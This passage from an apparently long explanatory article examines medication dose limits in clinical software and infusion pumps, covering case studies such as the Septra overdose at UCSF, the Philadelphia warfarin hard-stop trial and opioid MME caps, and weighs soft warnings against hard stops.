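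Duke University's children's hospital in North Carolina had to do something similar when it adapted ordering software designed for adults. A group of 15 pharmacists wrote the dosing rules from reference books, published research and their own experience, and a specialist doctor reviewed them (Ferranti, Horvath and colleagues, 2011, *Using a computerized provider order entry system*). The group started with the 100 drugs that the children's wards used most, then added others that carried a high risk of severe error. By July 2009 it had more than 2,300 rules for 375 drugs, and it reviewed the rules every two years.

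### What a maximum can limit

For most adults, paracetamol (acetaminophen) is limited to 1 g per dose and 4 g per day, so taking 1 g every three hours exceeds only the daily limit.

Doxorubicin, a cancer drug, has a lifetime limit because its damage to the heart accumulates. Its US label puts the risk of heart muscle disease at 1% to 2% after a total of 300 mg per square metre of body surface, and at 6% to 20% after 500 mg. If a patient gets 60 mg per square metre in each cycle, her eighth cycle takes her past a common limit of 450 mg, even though the order looks the same as the first seven. To detect this, the software needs her whole treatment history, including any doxorubicin she received at another hospital as a child.

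The danger with methotrexate is often how frequently it is taken. People with rheumatoid arthritis take a low dose, such as 15 mg, once a week. Taking that dose every day can destroy their bone marrow and kill them. A check on only the size of each dose would miss a mistaken daily order, because 15 mg is a normal single dose.

Other limits depend on the patient's body. The usual treatment dose of enoxaparin, which prevents clots from growing, is 1 mg per kilogram of body weight twice a day. The kidneys clear the drug, so patients with severe kidney impairment get that dose only once a day. *A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs* summarises a study by Chertow and colleagues of software that showed doctors the right dose and interval for each patient's kidney function. With the software, 67% of prescriptions had an appropriate dose and 59% had an appropriate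 frequency, compared with 54% and 35% without it.

### Why one number rarely fits

Methotrexate also treats cancer, at doses that would be lethal without protective measures. For osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, a standard dose is 12 g per square metre of body surface, or about 20 g for an average adult. That is more than 1,300 times the weekly arthritis dose. Patients survive it because doctors give plenty of fluid, measure the drug in the blood and start folinic acid about a day after the infusion begins. Folinic acid rescues healthy cells from the drug.

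No single maximum for methotrexate could be right, because a limit of 25 mg would block a potentially curative cancer treatment and a limit of 25 g would allow almost any mistake. The software has to check the indication, the condition the drug is meant to treat. A good rule would also check that folinic acid has been ordered as a rescue, because 20 g of methotrexate without it is deadly for a cancer patient too. Duke's system checked neither when Ferranti and colleagues described it, because the hospital still ordered chemotherapy on paper.

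Smaller differences are common. Under Duke's rules for the antibiotic ampicillin, newborns with meningitis in intensive care get 100 mg/kg every eight hours in their first week and 75 mg/kg every six hours after that. A 25 kg eight-year-old with meningitis can get 1,875 mg per dose on an adult ward, but would get 1,000 mg after a liver transplant. Some rules apply only in intensive care or the bone marrow transplant unit, because patients there need doses that could seriously harm other children.

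A drug that spreads poorly into fat can reach too high a level if the doctor doses an obese child by total weight. *A Quality Initiative to Improve Appropriate Medication Dosing in Pediatric Patients* describes software that suggests using a weight other than total weight for 31 drugs. One option, adjusted weight, is the ideal weight plus 0.4 times the excess over it. For a teenager who weighs 100 kg and has an ideal weight of 60 kg, the adjusted weight is 76 kg. At 5 mg/kg, the dose would be 500 mg by total weight, 380 mg by adjusted weight and 300 mg by ideal weight.

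### Checking an order

Suppose a doctor orders 0.3 g of paracetamol by mouth every six hours for a child who weighs 20 kg. A typical program would go through these steps:

1. It reads the drug, dose, unit, route and frequency from the order, and the child's age, weight, kidney function and indication from the record.
2. It converts the units. The dose is 300 mg, or 15 mg/kg, and four doses a day make 60 mg/kg.
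3. It looks up the rule for this drug, route and kind of patient. Here the rule allows 15 mg/kg per dose and 75 mg/kg per day, and never more than the adult limits of 1,000 mg and 4,000 mg.
4. It adds any paracetamol from the child's other orders, including mixtures such as cold remedies.
5. It compares the totals with the rule, then passes the order, warns the doctor or blocks it.

This order passes, but any of the steps can go wrong. For instance, a volume can't be converted into a dose without the concentration. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* gives the example of adrenaline, which comes in two strengths, being used in resuscitation. A 20 kg child should get 0.2 mg into a vein, which is 2 ml of the weaker solution. The same volume of the stronger solution contains 2 mg, and giving it by mistake can be fatal.

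The program may also find no matching rule, or several. In either case, Duke's software suggested no dose and let the doctor type one in, as on a paper order. It logged these cases so that staff could look for gaps in the rules. Doctors soon expected the computer to prevent bad decisions, and they worried when no rule appeared. Their worry was reasonable, because an order that no rule covers can look the same as one that has passed the check.

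Doctors at Duke could also replace a suggested dose with their own. If their dose was outside the range in the drug's rules, they had to retype it to continue. This soft limit is well designed because a doctor with a good reason for a high dose might still type an extra zero, and retyping the dose could reveal the slip when asking for the reason would not. However, the range seems to have been the widest that any of the drug's rules allowed, so a dose meant for intensive care could probably be entered on a general ward without retyping.

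After Duke introduced the system, reports of harmful drug events in its paediatric intensive care unit fell from 3.8 to 2.2 per 1,000 patient days. Staff made these reports voluntarily, so the drop may reflect less reporting rather than fewer harmful events.

### When the weight is wrong

Suppose someone weighs the same child in pounds and enters 44 in the kilograms box. At 15 mg/kg, the program calculates a dose of 660 mg instead of 300 mg. Checking the dose per kilogram doesn't catch the error, because 660 mg divided by the recorded 44 kg is 15 mg/kg. The adult cap of 1,000 mg doesn't catch it either.

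The child actually gets 33 mg/kg. *Pediatric Tape*, a test of medics in the US National Park Service, counted 33.75 mg/kg of paracetamol as a dosing error and 15 mg/kg as correct. A single dose of 33 mg/kg would probably do no lasting harm. Four a day total 132 mg/kg, well above the daily limit of 75 mg/kg, and several days at that level could damage the child's liver. The daily total of 2,640 mg is also below the adult cap.

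An adult cap would catch this mistake only in children who actually weigh more than about 30 kg, because the calculated dose doesn't pass 1,000 mg until the recorded weight is above about 67 kg.

The error has to be caught by checking the weight itself. Duke's software warned the doctor if a weight was below the 3rd percentile or above the 97th on growth charts. A typical six-year-old weighs about 20 kg, so 44 kg would be far above that range. The software also warned about a change of roughly 10% from the last recorded weight, although that threshold varied by ward. Only doctors and the clinicians who assist them could enter the weight used for dosing.

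These checks trigger false alarms because Duke treats many children who really are extremely light or heavy for their age. Doctors who get warnings about correct weights learn to ignore the other warnings too. Checking weights is still worthwhile, because *A validation of newly developed weight estimating tape for Korean pediatric patients* reports that weight-related mistakes account for more than 30% of dosing errors in children.

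### Testing pump limits for newborns

Kuitunen and colleagues tested their dose limits before using them, while hospitals often find out how good their limits are only afterwards. They read 601 reports of medication errors from the Helsinki unit and found 21 that involved a wrong infusion rate. The cause was clear in 11 of these, and six of the 11 were misplaced decimal points, three in the order and three at the pump. In one case the doctor had prescribed norepinephrine at 0.03 ml an hour and the pump ran at 0.3 ml an hour.

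The researchers set each limit at 1.1 times the highest usual dose, which leaves room for rounding. The 10% margin has some expert support. Specialists polled for *A modified Delphi to define drug dosing errors in pediatric critical care* generally regarded a dose more than 10% outside the reference range as an error, with a narrower margin for very toxic drugs. A German hospital system described in *Evaluating EHR-Integrated Digital Technologies for Medication-Related Outcomes and Health Equity* used a wider margin, warning doctors only when a dose was 30% above the patient's individual maximum.

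All the Helsinki limits were soft, because babies in intensive care sometimes need more than the usual maximum. Two researchers programmed pumps to give four drugs to imaginary babies weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg, first correctly and then with mistakes.

| What the researchers entered | Tests | Tests that set off an alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual dose | 32 | 0 |
| 10 times the dose | 32 | 32 |
| 5 times the dose | 32 | 26 |
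| Twice the dose | 32 | 12 |
| Another drug's infusion rate | 98 | 24 |

The limits worked perfectly for tenfold errors and caused no false alarms, but they missed most doublings and most mix-ups between drugs. The reason is that a maximum detects doses that would be too high for any baby, and many wrong doses would be right for a different one. Dopamine, which supports blood pressure, had a limit of 16.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A baby who should get 2 could get 10 without an alert. In general, an error that multiplies the dose by *k* sets off an alert only if:

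*k* × intended dose > limit

For this baby, *k* has to be more than 8.25. A limit of 9 would catch the fivefold error, but it would also trigger an alert for every baby who needs 10.

Some pumps also warn the nurse when a new rate differs from the patient's current one by more than a set percentage. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), who work for the pump maker Baxter, analysed 13.7 million infusions on the company's pumps in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*. These warnings came up about 20 times per 100 infusions, and staff overrode 97.8% of them. Doctors often have good reason to change a rate sharply in intensive care, so the percentage is as hard to choose as a maximum. The method also can't check the first rate a nurse enters.

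Kuitunen and colleagues favour a link that sends the order from the electronic record to the pump, leaving the nurse to confirm it. This would prevent many mistakes at the pump, but if the order contained a decimal error, the pump would still deliver the wrong dose.

### Learning thresholds from prescriptions

Committees also set limits that trigger alerts too often. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 491,830 dose-range alerts at two Saudi hospitals in two and a half years. Doctors overrode 97.8% of them. A doctor could trigger one by combining warfarin tablets of different strengths to make a 9 mg dose. Two pharmacists reviewed 36 of the overridden dose alerts and agreed with the doctor in 32. The sample is small, but it suggests that the rules were more at fault than the doctors.

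Some researchers have tried to find better thresholds in records of past prescriptions. Kawazoe and colleagues trained a program on 20,000 orders at a Japanese university hospital to predict the dose for each patient, then used the predictions to set alert thresholds for the eight drugs that caused the most alerts. The new thresholds would have halved the total number of alerts, with fewer for four of the drugs and more for the other four. The hospital did not put them into practice, according to Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*.

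MedAware is a commercial system that looks for unusual prescriptions, including unusual doses. A hospital in Israel ran it alongside its older rule-based alerts. Graafsma and colleagues report that MedAware issued alerts for 0.4% of prescriptions, compared with 37.1% for the older system. Doctors changed the treatment after 43% of MedAware's alerts, compared with 5.3% of the older system's.

*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* presents MedAware as leading to over eight times as many prescribing changes as the old system, which is true only per alert. For every 1,000 prescriptions, MedAware's four alerts led to about two changes, while the old system's 371 alerts led to about 20. Some of those 20 may have been trivial, and doctors may have missed important alerts among the other 350. Still, the figures support adding MedAware to the old rules more than replacing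 them.

A more basic weakness of a threshold learned from prescriptions is that it reflects what doctors usually do. If a hospital routinely gives too much of a drug, the program will treat that dose as normal. It may also flag a rare treatment that is correct, such as high-dose methotrexate in a hospital that seldom treats osteosarcoma. Training a program on known errors would avoid some of these problems, but good records of errors are scarce. *Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, including one that used cancelled orders as a stand-in for errors, although only about 70% of those orders were errors. Few of the studies tested their programs on new patients as they arrived or at another hospital.

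### A limit recalculated through the day

Insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, has no useful fixed maximum dose. Six units may be right before a large meal but dangerous before a run. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, so they need it supplied throughout the day. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, and a program adjusts an insulin pump every few minutes. In 2019, the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, placed such programs in its middle risk class, subject to special controls.

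Doses for meals still usually start with the user, who tells the device how much carbohydrate she is about to eat. *AIDCare*, a prototype for managing diabetes, sets out a formula of the kind that dose calculators use:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − active insulin

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The correction factor is how much one unit lowers glucose, and active insulin is what remains from earlier doses. The program changes a negative calculated dose to zero and reduces any dose above a set maximum to that maximum.

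Suppose a woman who is not eating has a glucose level of 250 mg/dl, a target of 110 and a correction factor of 50. Her insulin dose is (250 − 110) ÷ 50, or 2.8 units. If 2 units from an earlier dose are still active, the new dose falls to 0.8 units. If she didn't subtract active insulin, she could take 2.8 units, see little change after half an hour and take 2.8 more. Together the two doses could lower her glucose by 280 mg/dl, which exceeds her starting level of 250.

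Devices subtract active insulin in different ways. According to *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator* (Pinsker, Church and colleagues, 2022), the Omnipod 5 pump tracks insulin for earlier meals separately from insulin for earlier corrections. It never deducts active meal insulin from the dose for a new meal, presumably because that insulin is still needed for the earlier food. Suppose the same woman is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate, at 10 g per unit, with 4 units of meal insulin active. The *AIDCare* formula gives 6 + 2.8 − 4, or 4.8 units. Omnipod 5 cancels the correction and gives the full 6 units for the meal, before any adjustment for rising or falling glucose.

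The device estimates the amount of active insulin based on how long it assumes insulin lasts. *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* describes an Omnipod pump on which this setting can range from two to six hours. If insulin wore off at a steady rate, 4 units taken two hours ago would be gone on the two-hour setting, and the woman with a glucose level of 250 would get 2.8 units. On the six-hour setting, about 2.7 units would remain and she would get 0.1. Real insulin does not wear off steadily, and Moser, Zaharieva and colleagues (2024) warn in *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise* that the figure on the screen does not accurately reflect when insulin acts most strongly, typically one to two hours after a mealtime dose.

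Because these estimates can be wrong, the devices also limit how much insulin they deliver automatically. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* (Adolfsson, Hanas and colleagues, 2024) describes the limits on three systems. Basal insulin is the slow background supply.

| System | Cap on automatic insulin |
| --- | --- |
| MiniMed 780G | 12 corrections an hour, and 8% of the daily total in 45 minutes |
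| Omnipod 5 | Four times the basal rate that the system has worked out for the user |
| Control-IQ | 60% of the calculated correction, at most once an hour |

The MiniMed cap allows someone who uses 50 units a day to receive 4 units in 45 minutes. Control-IQ would give the woman in the example about 1.7 units instead of 2.8 if she had no active insulin. Omnipod 5 recalculates its basal rate each time the user changes the pump, about every three days, so its cap changes with the user's needs.

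Research systems have tried other caps. *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* caps the correction added to a meal dose at 2 units and requires two hours between corrections. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints* (Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues, 2020) limits the total insulin active in the body, with different limits for fasting and for the hours after a meal.

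Capping insulin at zero would be unsafe, because without insulin the body produces acids called ketones, which can be fatal. So when Omnipod 5 loses its sensor signal for more than 20 minutes, it can keep delivering basal insulin at either the rate it has calculated or the rate the user has programmed, whichever is lower (*Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes*).

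The caps can also be too low. A fever, for example, can raise a child's need for insulin faster than the system adapts. To compensate, Adolfsson and colleagues report, many people with Control-IQ keep spare profiles with settings 30%, 50% or 100% stronger. Others enter carbohydrate they have not eaten, which manufacturers advise against. The device then calculates a meal dose, and the caps on automatic corrections do not apply to it. On a pump that tracks meal insulin separately, such as Omnipod 5, that insulin would not reduce the dose for the next real meal.

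## What happens when limits cannot be overridden

Most dose checks in hospitals are soft limits, so a doctor can dismiss the warning and go ahead. Hard limits prevent some of the mistakes that result, but they also block some orders that patients need.

In 2013 Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare disorder that causes repeated infections, went to a children's hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a colonoscopy. He was due one tablet of Septra, an antibiotic, but the staff gave him 39. Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at UCSF, built his book *The Digital Doctor* around the case and discussed it in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015).

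The book traces the mistake to a mix-up of units. A doctor meant to order 160 mg, the amount in one tablet, but the order screen was set to milligrams per kilogram, so the software multiplied 160 by the boy's weight of 38.6 kg to get 6,176 mg. *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, published by The Doctor Weighs In, gives this as 38½ tablets. The doctor and a pharmacist each dismissed an overdose warning. Colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts", according to *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on PSNet, AHRQ's patient safety website.

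The last check was the nurse, Brooke Levitt. In The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), Wachter writes that she thought the dose was large but didn't want to bother the busy head nurse. She scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the system indicated that 39 tablets was correct. A barcode check compares the tablets with the order, so it can't catch a mistake in the order. Hours later the boy had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

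A hard limit that blocked any single order above ten tablets would have stopped the overdose without getting in the way of normal treatment. The highest doses of Septra are for a severe fungal pneumonia, and even then a boy of his weight would get about five tablets' worth a day.

CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a fatal case in which the right limit is harder to define. A patient who should have had about 62 micrograms of digoxin a day arrived at a rehabilitation centre with an order for 625. The software warned the pharmacist that this exceeded the maximum daily dose. The centre's policy was to call the doctor about such discrepancies, but the software let the pharmacist continue without calling. A hard stop could have enforced the policy. However, doctors sometimes give that much digoxin on the first day of treatment, so the limit would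 have to apply only to continuing daily doses.

### How often people dismiss warnings

In both cases, somebody overrode a correct warning. Overrides are routine, and many are justified. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. The most common reasons clinicians gave were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

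Pharmacists, doctors or other reviewers then judged whether each override was reasonable. Overrides of allergy warnings usually were, often because the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. Results for other alerts varied widely between hospitals, with reviewers finding between 44% and 89% of dose alert overrides reasonable, and between 12% and 88% of overrides of kidney function alerts. Some of this variation reflects how well each hospital had written its rules, so an override rate is hard to interpret until somebody has checked a sample of the orders.

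One of these studies looked at maximum-dose alerts in intensive care. Clinicians overrode 93% of them, and reviewers found 88.8% of the overrides appropriate. If the hospital had made all these limits hard, it would have blocked roughly eight appropriate orders for each inappropriate one. Insulin was the most common drug in these overrides, according to PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides*, and a fixed maximum dose suits it badly.

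Five of the 23 studies looked at adverse drug events, and Poly and colleagues report an increase after inappropriate overrides in all five. In one of them, a 2018 intensive care study by Wong and colleagues, actual or potential harm was about six times as likely after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one. Some patients also came to harm after appropriate overrides, which is unsurprising because people who need unusual doses tend to be very ill.

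Clinicians who see too many warnings stop reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue. PSNet reports that the monitors on 66 intensive care beds at one hospital produced more than 2 million alerts in a month, and that primary care staff in the US Veterans Affairs system got more than 100 alerts a day. Most alerts from ordering software have no clinical consequence, so doctors are usually right to dismiss them and get into the habit of doing so. Software companies have been slow to remove trivial warnings because they fear being sued if a patient suffers harm that a removed warning might have prevented.

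Software can show fewer alerts without blocking anything. It can check a patient's kidney tests before warning about a drug that damages kidneys, and it can interrupt the doctor only for severe risks. Hospitals need to do this anyway, because a hard limit based on a poor rule is worse than a warning based on the same rule.

### What the reviews of hard stops found

In *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (2018), Powers and colleagues at Yale reviewed 32 studies. Outcomes improved in 79% of the studies that measured them, and process measures, such as whether doctors ordered the recommended test, improved in 88%. Only half of the studies that looked specifically at patients' health found an improvement, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, though that article swaps the 79% and 88%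 figures.

Four studies compared hard stops with soft ones, and the hard stops did better in three. In the fourth, which concerned orders to keep patients in restraints that doctors have to renew, both kinds of alert did better than no alert, but neither got the orders renewed faster than the other. Only one comparison measured an effect on the delivery of care, which was money saved on duplicate laboratory tests. No study compared how often patients were harmed under the two kinds of alert.

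Some of the stops were also fairly weak, such as forms that a doctor only had to fill in before she could continue.

Doctors found ways around several of these stops. One hospital required them to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a clinical note template. They recorded it no more often than before, and some said they avoided the template because of the stop. At another hospital, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay under the alert threshold. Where a pain assessment was compulsory, many clinicians clicked through it as fast as possible, even if their answers were contradictory.

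False data is particularly dangerous when the limit depends on the patient's details. A doctor who enters a higher weight to get one dose past a limit also raises the calculated maximum for every other drug dosed by weight. With a soft limit, the doctor could have overridden the warning and left the correct weight in the record. People with diabetes similarly distort their pump's calculations when they enter carbohydrate they have not eaten.

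Doctors accepted hard stops more readily where the hospital had involved them in the design and responded quickly to complaints. In one study, the researchers thought acceptance was good because the stops were rare.

*Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* describes a hard stop on unnecessary tests that seems to have worked well. *C. difficile* is a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, but only 10% to 20% of hospital patients with diarrhoea have the infection. The sensitive test that hospitals use also detects the bacterium in people who carry it harmlessly, and doctors may then treat them unnecessarily. The hard stop reduced both testing and the recorded infection rate, and nobody reported harm from delayed testing. The lower rate doesn't by itself show that fewer people were ill, because a hospital that tests fewer people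 will record fewer infections anyway. Still, a wrongly blocked test is easier to correct than a wrongly blocked treatment, provided somebody is monitoring the patient.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), a larger review, covered 69 studies of prescribing alerts of all kinds, and 58 of them found that prescribing improved. Randomised trials, the most reliable of these studies, found improvement less often (8 of 13, compared with 50 of the 56 others). Most of the others compared periods before and after a hospital introduced an alert, and only 12 of the 56 allowed for seasonal changes.

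Dose checks led to improvements in six of the seven studies in this review where their effect could be isolated. The seventh, the only randomised trial among them, found no effect. Only 11 of the review's 69 studies reported what happened to patients, and seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or a shorter stay in intensive care. In one of the other four, surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic courses around heart surgery, although the researchers considered the rate acceptable.

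Bell and colleagues provide good evidence that alerts change what doctors order, but much weaker evidence that making an alert impossible to dismiss improves patients' health. They do not report separate results for these hard stops.

### The warfarin trial

The most informative study of a hard stop is a randomised trial at two academic hospitals in Philadelphia, which Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010. It involved the antibiotic that Pablo Garcia took, whose generic name is trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The antibiotic slows the breakdown of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, so a patient who takes both may bleed dangerously.

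The trial assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. In the first, a doctor who tried to prescribe the two drugs together was stopped and had to call the pharmacy to continue, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The researchers called this a "nearly" hard stop because the call could lift it. The second group followed the hospitals' usual practice. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

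| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Patients with an important treatment delay | 4 | none reported |

The stop was very successful by the trial's own measure, but four patients who needed treatment immediately had to wait for it, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, with delays of up to three days. The university's review board, which protects people in research, ended the trial after six months.

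Accounts conflict on whether patients were harmed. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, announced that none of the four patients was. Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the stop "worked extremely well, but putting it in place actually hurt people". Some infections and clots can kill within days, so the board had good reason to act whether or not these four patients recovered fully.

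The stop may still have done more good than harm. If doctors in the first group had responded like those in the second, they would have dropped the order after about 26 of their 194 alerts instead of 111. The stop therefore prevented about 85 orders, and it delayed treatment for four patients. If a delay is as bad as a serious bleed, the stop's benefit equals its harm when the drug combination causes serious bleeding in about 5% of the patients who would have received it. The trial was not designed to measure that percentage, and the outcome it did measure was a poor substitute.

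A doctor who doesn't reorder a drug after a hard stop may have found a safer antibiotic, or she may have given up. Bell and colleagues note that the stop led to "inadvertent warfarin discontinuation", so some doctors removed the wrong drug. The trial would have counted this as a desired response if the doctor left the order alone for ten minutes. Anyone who judges a hard stop by how many orders it prevents will also count such errors as successes.

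The stop also presented doctors with a choice between the two drugs, although they can sometimes give both safely by lowering the warfarin dose and testing the blood often. A better rule could have offered this option as an order the doctor could place at once, with the pharmacist reviewing it afterwards.

### A pump limit that stops at the edge of the library

A nurse cannot override a hard limit on an infusion pump but can bypass it. The limits are stored in the pump's drug library, so they don't apply in basic mode, where the nurse enters a rate without choosing a drug.

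Souza and colleagues benchmarked alerts from Baxter pumps at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. For every 100 infusions programmed with the drug library, the average hospital had 2.5 hard-limit alerts and 10.6 soft-limit alerts, as well as frequent warnings about sharp rate changes. Staff overrode 92.9% of the soft-limit alerts. As with doctors' alerts, this doesn't show that staff were careless, since many hospital patients need doses outside the usual range.

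Souza and colleagues also counted "good catches", meaning alerts after which somebody reprogrammed the pump. Hard limits produced the fewest alerts but accounted for 68% of the 425,898 good catches. This is not strong evidence for hard limits, because a nurse cannot continue with the same settings after a hard-limit alert, so every such alert counts as a good catch. The count therefore includes cases in which the original dose was right, and apparently also those in which the nurse switched to basic mode and gave it anyway. The soft-limit figure is more informative because staff could have carried on with the same settings. They changed them after about 80,600 soft-limit alerts, so soft limits do catch things that nurses regard as mistakes.

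Nurses ran 542,051 infusions in basic mode, about 4% of all infusions. At the hospital that used the library least, the figure was 27%. The data don't show how many of these infusions followed a hard limit. Souza and colleagues found practically no correlation between hospitals' hard-limit alerts and their use of the library, which suggests that hard limits weren't driving many nurses out of it. Nurses may leave for more ordinary reasons, such as an emergency or a drug that the library doesn't include.

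Leaving the library is dangerous even when the nurse has a good reason. Suppose the hard limit for a blood pressure drug is 20 micrograms per kilogram per minute and a doctor decides that a patient needs 22. The nurse can give that dose only in basic mode, which has none of the library's limits. If she then enters a rate ten times too high, no alert appears, although the library would have blocked the mistake.

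A hospital could avoid this by setting a soft limit at 20 and a hard one at 60. It could also let a pharmacist or senior doctor authorise a higher limit for one patient while leaving the rest of the library in force. Removing basic mode would make the hard limit absolute, but an error in the library could then prevent a nurse from giving a drug that a patient needs within minutes.

### How an opioid guideline became a set of caps

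The hard stops discussed so far caused trouble in a few unusual cases. Opioid limits affected many more people, and they provide the strongest argument against turning a dose figure into a rule.

Doctors compare opioids by converting them to morphine milligram equivalents (MME). The daily dose of each drug is multiplied by a factor for its strength, and the results are added together:

MME per day = (dose₁ × factor₁) + (dose₂ × factor₂) + …

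Oxycodone has a conversion factor of 1.5, so 60 mg a day is 90 morphine milligram equivalents (MME). In March 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, published a guideline for primary care doctors treating chronic pain. It advised them to reassess the benefits and risks before raising a dose to 50 MME a day, and to avoid going to 90 or "carefully justify" doing so. The guideline was voluntary and did not apply to active cancer treatment, palliative care or end-of-life care. The CDC acknowledged that the evidence behind the dose advice had notable limitations.

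In software terms, 90 MME was a soft limit on raising a dose. States, a drug benefit manager and a pharmacy chain soon set harder limits. Maine passed a law in 2016 that capped most prescriptions at 100 MME a day and gave patients already on higher doses until July 2017 to come down, with exceptions such as cancer pain. CVS Caremark, which manages drug benefits for insurers and employers, introduced a 90 MME limit in 2018 that doctors could exceed only by applying for an exception. Walmart's pharmacies limited first prescriptions for acute pain to seven days and 50 MME. By the end of 2018, more than half the states had laws limiting opioid prescriptions, usually by the number of days.

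Early in 2018, Medicare proposed that its drug plans should block prescriptions at 90 MME. After doctors and patients objected, it instead adopted a rule that requires pharmacists to consult the prescriber at that level and lets plans set a firmer block at 200 MME or more.

A patient who has taken 120 MME a day for years has adapted to the drug, so a dose that might kill a new patient may leave her alert, and a sudden cut causes withdrawal and often severe pain. The guideline's figure was mainly about whether to increase a dose. It was never meant to force a reduction, but that is what happens when an insurer or pharmacy refuses to supply more than 90 MME.

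In April 2019 the FDA warned that it had received reports of serious harm, including suicide, in patients whose doctors had stopped opioids suddenly or cut the dose too fast. The same month, the guideline's lead developers wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that people were misapplying it, for example by imposing rigid dose limits and reducing doses abruptly.

Agnoli and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2021) measured the risk in 113,618 American patients who had been taking at least 50 MME a day for a year. They compared periods after a dose reduction of 15% or more with periods without one.

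| Emergency or hospital visits per 100 patients a year | After a reduction | No reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overdose or withdrawal | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| Mental health crisis | 7.6 | 3.3 |

If the dose reductions caused the whole difference, they led to one extra visit for overdose or withdrawal for every 26 patients followed for a year. Faster reductions were associated with higher risks. In a 2020 *BMJ* study of US veterans, Oliva and colleagues reported that those who stopped opioids were more likely to die from overdose or suicide, and that the increase was greatest in people who had taken them longest.

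Neither study was a trial, and doctors often reduce a dose because a patient is already doing badly. Someone who shows signs of addiction or depression may be both more likely to have her dose cut and more likely to overdose whatever her doctor does. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences, but not for what a doctor noticed and didn't write down. They also didn't know which reductions were due to a cap. Even so, the results make it very hard to defend a rule that forces reductions on everybody above a threshold, because the people who wrote such rules had no good evidence that forcing them was safe.

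Defenders of the caps have a reasonable case. Higher doses are associated with more overdoses. In a 2010 study by Dunn and colleagues, patients on at least 100 mg of morphine or its equivalent had about nine times the overdose risk of those on less than 20 mg. The benefit of long-term opioids is also doubtful. In a 2018 trial by Krebs and colleagues, 240 patients with chronic back pain or arthritis took either opioids or other painkillers for a year, and the opioid group functioned no better.

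American pharmacies also dispensed fewer opioids, with prescriptions falling from 81 per 100 people in 2012 to 43 in 2020. The decline began before the guideline and sped up after it, particularly for high doses. Overdose deaths kept rising over these years, mainly because of illegally made fentanyl. Deaths might have risen even more without the caps, so the increase doesn't prove that the caps failed, but lower prescribing isn't enough to show that they saved lives.

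Hard limits are much easier to defend for new patients. People who never start a high dose don't have to come down from one, and a short first prescription leaves fewer spare tablets in the house. Since January 2018, North Carolina's STOP Act has limited a first opioid prescription for acute pain to five days, or seven after surgery. The law allows the doctor to prescribe more after another consultation if the patient is still in pain, but that consultation is harder to get for somebody who lives far from a clinic or can't take time off work.

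The pre-filled orders described in *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* are probably a better way to apply this law than alerts, because they steer the doctor towards a short course without showing a warning and let her change the number. The study's interviews describe how the law worked in clinics, but they can't show whether patients were better off.

In November 2022, the CDC revised its guideline and removed the dose figures from the 12 formal recommendations. In the supporting text, it still noted that many patients get little extra relief above 50 MME while their risk continues to rise. The agency advised against stopping opioids abruptly unless the patient's life is in danger, and suggested reductions of about 10% a month for people who have taken them for a year or more. It also warned against using the recommendations as inflexible standards,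 but it could not repeal the state laws and insurers' rules based on the old figures.

A hard cap can also block a prescription whose dose has not changed. When the CDC revised its conversion factors for morphine milligram equivalents (MME), it raised the one for hydromorphone, a strong opioid, from 4 to 5. A patient taking 20 mg a day went from 80 MME to 100. Software with a 90 MME limit would have allowed her prescription before the update and blocked it afterwards.

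### When blocking is worth the risk

The choice between a soft and a hard limit matters only for orders that a doctor would push through a warning. Suppose a share *p* of these orders is dangerous, each dangerous order does harm *H* on average, and blocking a good order does harm *D*. The hard limit is better if:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

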